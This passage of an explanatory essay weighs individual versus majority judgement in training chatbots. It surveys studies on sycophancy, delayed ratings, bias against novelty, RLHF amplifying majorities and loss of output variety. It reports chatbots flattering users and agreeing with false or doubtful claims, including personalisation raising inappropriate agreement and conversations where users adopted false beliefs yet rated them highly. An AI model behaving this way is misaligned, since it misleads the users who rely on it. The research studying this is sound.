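| Community Alignment: raters in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was modest overall and often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. That seems right for two of the datasets, but Arena's visitors favoured agreement more on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Of the three groups of raters, only Arena's visitors were clearly judging answers to their own requests. This suggests that people may be worst at recognising flattery when they are the ones being flattered, although the datasets also differ in their requests and instructions.

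In another experiment, on personalisation, researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect of the user's profile fell to 3.87 points when a long series of science and maths questions separated it from the message.

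The researchers expect smaller effects in ordinary use because the users were invented and the messages were designed to invite flattery. The result still complicates Gârbacea's plan to personalise tone but not accuracy, because a profile that helps a chatbot match the man's humour may also make it more likely to tell him what he wants to hear.

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed real users of a personalised chatbot over several sessions. They expressed no more regret than a control group about what they had shared or decided, and they found the answers equally appropriate. But users would not have regretted bad advice unless they realised it was bad.

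### Asking the user later

A defender of individual judgement can accept all this evidence and still leave the decision to the user. The developer only has to ask for the user's verdict later, such as the morning after the party, when it will be closer to considered judgement than first approval.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an answer's usefulness often depends on what happens after the user acts on it. They tested this idea with 200 people who used a chatbot to choose a product. One version of the chatbot had been trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. A language model gave the ratings for both versions. The simulated outcome did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gained nothing by overselling.

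The 200 people then rated the two versions from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether the product met their requirements:

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Users' first ratings barely indicated which chatbot was better. But the purchases were imaginary, users gave both ratings in one sitting, and a television either has the required resolution or it doesn't. The man would find it harder to tell whether his speech bored the guests or they were tired after a long day.

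In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected later ratings in everyday life. A browser extension prompted eight people to rate chatbot answers, and to rate them again when a related email appeared. They gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these conversations, falling in 32. Relying on ChatGPT's answer, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied.

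The study was meant to test the method, and its numbers are weak evidence about users in general. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. Only one of five qualities, trust, showed a statistically significant change. If the five tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result more than a fifth of the time.

A user's initial approval can also last. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 62% of people who talked to a chatbot about a breakup reported a sudden insight the same day, compared with 19% of a control group. A week later, the figures were 56% and 23% among those who replied, though those who didn't reply may have felt differently.

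Asking users to rate an answer again later doesn't help if they never discover the mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs or make personal decisions for them. Conversations with these signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where people had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, but above average where they had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Most users in the latter group expressed continued belief instead of regret, so they would probably have given the same ratings if surveyed later. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

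### Who may overrule the user?

If the user never finds out that an answer failed, somebody else has to say so. The objection is that this is paternalistic, because an outsider overrides an adult's choice for that adult's own good. The outsider may be wrong about the facts, and even one who is right may have no authority to decide what should matter to the user. For example, some people would rather hear that their speech is wonderful than give a better one.

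Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry, arguing that people have to discover their own values and that an AI which substitutes its own judgements risks disempowering them, even if the aim is to help them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list possible harms from wrongly challenging a user as well as from wrongly agreeing. An unnecessary challenge might, for example, talk someone out of a correct medical decision or make them doubt something they had perceived accurately.

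Letting an AI judge decide doesn't solve the problem either, because grading answers by admirable values can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 such values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. A language model then turned each value into grading rules. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. A small model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained on the opposite rules. The effect is small, and the researchers chose the values to produce it.

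The charge of paternalism applies less to informing someone than to controlling him. If a chatbot tells the man that nine minutes is too long, he is still free to speak for nine minutes, and Mill allowed far more insistent advice. The man also asked for an opinion, so a frank reply respects his request better than a flattering one. If he says he knows the speech is long and only wants encouragement before he stands up, the chatbot can encourage him without pretending the speech is short.

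Training is harder to defend in this way because it changes the answers before anyone asks for them. When OpenAI withdrew its update, it overruled the users who liked the new version. But OpenAI had chosen that version for them, so restoring the old one did not take away a choice they had made. The company could have respected individual judgement more fully by letting users choose between a franker and a gentler style, with the same facts in both.

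### When enjoyment is the whole benefit

Suppose the man asks for a limerick about his cat and laughs at it. If he only wanted to be amused, his laughter is the benefit, and no later evidence could show that he wasn't amused. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to questions of taste, for which they have no reference answer.

A second rating would mean something different for creative writing. Jokes wear out, so a user who rates one lower two days later wasn't wrong to laugh at first. A later rating of a poem matters more if the reader wanted a poem to keep. Hume warned that showy writing soon loses its appeal, and a reader might love a poem's rhymes at first and find them mechanical a week later. None of these studies of delayed ratings tested that. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tracked topics including shopping, travel and drafting emails, but not creative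 writing.

Many creative answers, such as the toast for Ruth, have a purpose beyond pleasing the user. A poem for a grieving friend may please the sender but hurt the recipient. Asking the user again after the event therefore makes as much sense for these answers as it does for a television.

If the man instead writes the limerick himself and asks what the chatbot thinks, praise may please him without helping him write a better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters often preferred the more agreeable answer when people made unverifiable claims about their own actions or work, by 8.6 points in HH-RLHF and 7.9 in Arena, though not in Community Alignment. An agreeable answer does no obvious harm to someone who writes limericks for fun, but it could mislead someone who is about to send them to a publisher.

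## Whether majority judgement works against unconventional answers

Eighty out of a hundred raters preferred the thank-you to the stapler line, perhaps because their sense of humour differs from that of the man who made the request. But majority voting might also put unconventional answers at a disadvantage regardless of their merits. If so, even a large majority would be weak evidence of how good an answer is.

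Majority judgement could work against unconventional answers in three ways. Raters may dislike unfamiliar answers, the voting rule may favour answers that offend nobody, or training may make a model give the conventional answer almost every time even if it was only slightly more popular with raters. If raters are biased, leaving the decision to one user won't necessarily help, because that user may share the bias. If the problem is the voting rule or the training, a developer can change it and still follow what most people want.

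### Do people dislike new ideas?

People usually say they like creativity. *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) tested whether they also hold a negative view of it that they don't admit to. The researchers timed 73 people as they sorted words like "novel" and "practical" together with pleasant words like "sunshine" or unpleasant ones like "vomit". Someone who is faster when "novel" shares a key with "vomit" presumably associates novelty with bad things. To create uncertainty, the researchers told 28 of the participants that they might win extra money in a lottery. On average, these 28 had worse associations with creativity than with practicality, while the other 45 had better ones. When asked directly, both groups rated the two about equally.

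In a second experiment, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that it has more than one. They then rated the creativity of a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust its fabric and cool the foot. Those who had argued for a single solution gave it 5.06 out of 7, and the others gave it 5.76.

The bias seems to depend on the situation, since people who felt less uncertain leaned towards creativity. Pairwise comparisons might encourage it, because a rater who has to pick the better of two toasts is also looking for a single best solution, but nobody in these experiments compared chatbot answers. The evidence is also modest, since the students judged only one product, both groups thought it creative, and their hidden associations accounted for only about an eighth of the gap between the groups. The man may also feel more uncertain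 than any rater, because he has to say the line to forty accountants, so he could be the one who picks the thank-you.

Experts can also mark down very novel ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. There, 142 accomplished researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, from 1 to 10 without seeing the authors' names. The study measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. It estimated that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, after allowing for factors such as the topic and the author's publications. A little novelty raised scores, and the fall came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

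Nobody knew how good the proposals were, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel research tends to turn out worse. But if the reviewers were wrong, adding more reviewers would not have helped, because they would have shared the same error.

Some people judge novel work better than others. Justin Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then compared their predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but not of their own. A follow-up experiment suggested that creators do better because their work involves both thinking up ideas and evaluating them, whereas managers mostly evaluate.

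Berg's results give some support to relying on qualified judges, provided that the judges have made things themselves and aren't judging their own work. The results are not evidence against majority judgement, because Berg measured success by the audience's response. The unusual acts that managers wrongly rejected were ones the audience liked.

### Original but less useful

Raters could also vote against original answers without disliking novelty at all. They may want useful answers, and original ones may be less useful.

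*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, July 2026) reports evidence of a trade-off between originality and utility. The researchers gave six small open language models the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a brick or a fork, and had people rate the answers from 0 to 100. Among the models' ordinary answers, utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, an answer that is one standard deviation above average in originality has about a 29% chance of being above average in utility. People who voted only for utility would therefore reject most of the highly original answers.

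When the researchers altered the models' parameters to make their answers more original, utility fell again. One altered model proposed hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba. Raters found this original and surprising, but less useful than average.

The test exaggerates the problem for a chatbot because it asks for uses of a brick other than building, which is the most useful one. A toast has no equally obvious best form. The raters also judged how useful an idea looked without trying it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it hard to see novelty and practicality as going together, so some of the negative correlation between novelty and usefulness may come from the raters' expectations instead of the ideas.

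### Answers that divide people

New ideas also produce more disagreement. The University of Utah reports that its researcher Wayne Johnson found that the more unconventional a film or company is, the more opinions about it vary. He and Devon Proudfoot of Cornell University ran five experiments with material such as business pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*, films from the Sundance festival, abstract art and unusual sandwiches, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*. Johnson explains in *The fate of novel ideas* (2024) that people treat disagreement as a sign of risk, so they value creative ideas less. A manager may drop an idea with mixed reviews even if it has the same average rating as a safer one.

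A vote count has no such fear of disagreement. What matters is how the opinions are spread. Suppose everyone gives the thank-you 6 out of 10, and the stapler line also averages 6:

| Ratings of the stapler line | Average | Share who prefer it to the thank-you |
|---|---|---|
| 20% give it 10, 80% give it 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 50% give it 10, 50% give it 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 80% give it 7, 20% give it 2 | 6 | 80% |

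Majority voting works against the line if a few people love it and most find it slightly worse than the thank-you, and in its favour if a few hate it and most find it slightly better. Johnson and Proudfoot's finding that opinions spread out does not show which pattern is more common among unconventional answers.

Other rules are less neutral. If the ratings split along a lasting division between two groups, bridging would choose the thank-you in all three cases, because only it satisfies both groups. The Borda count, which standard reward models follow, also tends to favour broadly acceptable answers. A developer who wants to give unconventional answers a fair chance should therefore check whether the rule is the cause before blaming the voters.

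### How training magnifies a lead

Even an unbiased vote can make unconventional answers rare if training exaggerates the result. How far it does so depends on *s*, the strength of the training in the RLHF multiplier *e*^(*sr*). If 80% of raters prefer the thank-you, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead in score of log(80/20), which multiplies its odds against the stapler line by 4^*s*. For two toasts that start out equally likely, the trained chatbot gives the winner this often:

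| Vote | Strength of 1 | Strength of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 52% | 69% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% |

At a strength of 1, the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to its votes, so an answer preferred by 40% of voters appears 40% of the time. At a strength of 10, the chatbot almost never gives that answer. The voters are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's setting.

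*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes much of the loss of variety in trained models to the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, because this penalty also controls how varied the answers are. The paper proposes controlling the two separately, so that developers can increase variety without changing how strongly the chatbot is kept to that behaviour. In tests on stories, this increased variety while preserving quality. Making the choice of each word more random also added variety, but the writing became less fluent.

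Magnifying a majority does the most damage when the vote is weak evidence of what people prefer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, warns that when raters agree only about as often as chance, their majority is a "fragile artifact" of who happened to take part. Suppose people are evenly split over two toasts and eleven raters choose one by six votes to five. A chatbot trained on that vote alone, at a strength of 10, would give the winning toast 86% of the time, although another eleven raters might well have chosen the other. Real reward models learn from many pairs at once, which somewhat reduces the effect of chance.

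### A taste for the familiar

Biased raters and strong training can also combine. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that training turns this slight preference into a large loss of variety. They call the preference typicality bias. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use *p*, the probability that a model gives it before any training on human preferences. The score then has two parts:

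*score* = *quality* + α × log *p*

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for RLHF gives

*new probability* ∝ *p* × *e*^(*s* × *quality* + *s* × α × log *p*)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%. Since *e*^(*s*α log *p*) is the same as *p*^(*s*α), the two powers of *p* combine:

*new probability* ∝ *p*^(1 + *s*α) × *e*^(*s* × *quality*)

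If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, so likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose three toasts are equally good, and the original model gives the thank-you 60% of the time, the joke about the office coffee 30% and the stapler line 10%. Without typicality bias, training would not change these figures. With α at 0.1 and *s* at 10, the exponent is 2, and the figures become 78%, 20% and 2%. With α at 0.5, the exponent is 6, and the stapler line appears about twice in 100,000 answers. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for requests with many good answers.

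This derivation doesn't require a majority. A reward model trained only on the man's own ratings would have the same effect if he slightly preferred familiar text. Collecting more votes doesn't help either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a perfectly estimated reward can still preserve the bias.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, they checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating, instead of 50%. In four other collections, raters preferred the more typical answer 54% to 62% of the time, though the ratings in one of them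 came from GPT-4 rather than people.

This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be typical, but weaker evidence that raters are biased towards typical answers. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text to which a model assigns very low probability is often defective, and that making a model's word choices more random adds more incoherence than novelty. A rater who rejects text for these defects is judging it correctly. In addition, HelpSteer's ratings are for helpfulness, so they may reveal little about how people judge jokes and stories.

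The size of the effect is uncertain too. The derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, but the test used an average over its words or word fragments. For an answer of 100 words, the measured α of 0.57 corresponds to only about 0.006 in the formula. With *s* at 10, the exponent would be about 1.06, not 6.7. An exponent of 1.06 can still matter, because the probabilities of two long answers may differ by an enormous factor, but the effect is much weaker than the measured α suggests.

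### Variety lost before anyone votes

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of one model's poems at each stage, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. Variety fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after the imitation stage, then to 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training began. Preference training still halved the remaining variety, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF, a form of preference training, also reduced variety.

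A model can pick up a cliché from its training examples even if no rater prefers it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Fixed chat formats and training on text by other models can also narrow a model's writing. But imitation does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models ended up more varied than the texts they were meant to match.

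*Is the Judge Its Twin?* gives another reason to doubt that votes explain everything. Later training made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing when judging.

### Asking for less likely answers

If training makes unusual answers rare but doesn't erase them, a different request may still produce them. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking the chatbot for five answers and the probability of each. A chatbot asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but asking for a set with probabilities should bring its answers closer to the range it could produce before that training. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below 10%.

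In one test, the researchers asked for a story that began "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary request, all three published examples began with a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. The examples from the new request featured an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

People rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

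| Type of writing | One answer at a time | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. Verbalized sampling also takes more computation, and weaker models sometimes write worse when they use it. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge quality, so it is less certain that human readers would like the new stories as much as the old ones.

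Still, the result matters for the dispute between individual and majority judgement. If a chatbot can write the stapler line even after training on the majority's votes, the majority determines which toast the man sees when he asks for only one, but he can still get the stapler line with a different request.

### Do chatbots all write alike?

The same loss of variety may extend across companies. Jiang and colleagues, whose collection of ratings showed how often people disagree about generated answers, also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When they plotted the answers by similarity, two groups stood out, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. They named the effect the Artificial Hivemind. On a scale where 1 means practically identical, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in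 79% of cases across 100 open-ended requests. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers. There were also many less common comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%. In data from 43 of the original study's models, it was 90.2%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The models therefore had one dominant metaphor rather than two. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics tested.

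Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very low. Two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison implied.

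Neither study had human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a hundred people might give much the same answers as the chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also tested whether rewording the prompt would make the answers more varied. In one version, they told the chatbot that it was a poet known for startling images, and in another, they asked it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. All five rewordings increased the measured variety. With the two most effective, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers couldn't be classified. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

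They presented this as evidence against the claim that only changes in training can restore variety. Jiang and colleagues take a milder position in a version of their paper, where training is one part of a broader solution that doesn't require users to choose special settings. The disagreement is then mostly about who should do the work of restoring variety. Developers can reword requests without involving users, so changing the wording need not burden users either.

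Neither paper shows that majority voting caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the reasons for the similarity between models were unclear, and suggested shared data or text written by other AI systems as possible causes. To test the effect of voting, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same requests, with one copy following the majority and others following individual users or experts, and compare what the copies write.

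### When everyone chooses the same thing

Writing can become more uniform even when every writer decides alone. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could get one idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest worked without help. Six hundred other people rated the stories. Stories written with AI ideas scored higher for creativity, especially those by less creative writers, but they were also more similar to one another.

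GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment is weak evidence about how good ideas from today's models are. Other studies have found a similar loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites one in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas, and another in which people wrote less varied essays with a language model. But in a large online experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, the group's ideas became more varied when people saw many AI ideas among those of earlier participants, though individual ideas were no more creative. The effect seems to depend on whether AI adds to the ideas people see or replaces them.

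Individual judgement protects the person who wants something different, but it doesn't guarantee variety across all users. Each writer in Doshi and Hauser's study could accept or ignore the AI's ideas without being overruled by a majority, and many produced a better-liked story by using those ideas. If a thousand people ask for a retirement toast and each happily accepts the first draft, the result may be a thousand similar toasts.

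### Move 37 and the missing scoreboard

In March 2016, the AI system AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that expert commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

The system had first learned to imitate human players, much as a chatbot learns from example answers. Its developers then had it play against itself and rewarded it for winning. If they had instead asked a hundred Go players to vote on each move, training on those votes would probably have taught the system not to play this move. A single win doesn't prove that one move was good, since a game has many moves. But Go has a definite winner, and the system can play millions of games to find out which moves work.

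A story has no final score to judge it by. Sales and clicks measure popularity, so relying on them makes the majority the judge again, and relying on prizes does the same for experts. Some creative answers can be tested by whether they achieve their purpose, such as making the man's guests laugh. For a story that someone reads only for pleasure, the closest test may be whether it still pleases after some time has passed. Hume looked at whether works lasted for centuries, but a developer could check after a month.

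Suppose the developer randomly gives 200 readers either a conventional story or an unconventional one and asks them to rate it the same day. A month later, without warning, the developer asks them to say how much of the story they remember, reread it and rate it again. If readers rated the unconventional story lower only because it was unfamiliar, the gap between the two stories' ratings should narrow. If the gap stays the same, the first ratings probably reflected their taste accurately.

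This test also has a flaw, because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, regardless of quality. Having readers reread the conventional story too controls for part of this effect, but a strange story has more room to become familiar. The developer could therefore also check which readers choose another story of the same kind when free to pick any kind. That would show whether they had acquired a taste for such stories or had only got used to one.
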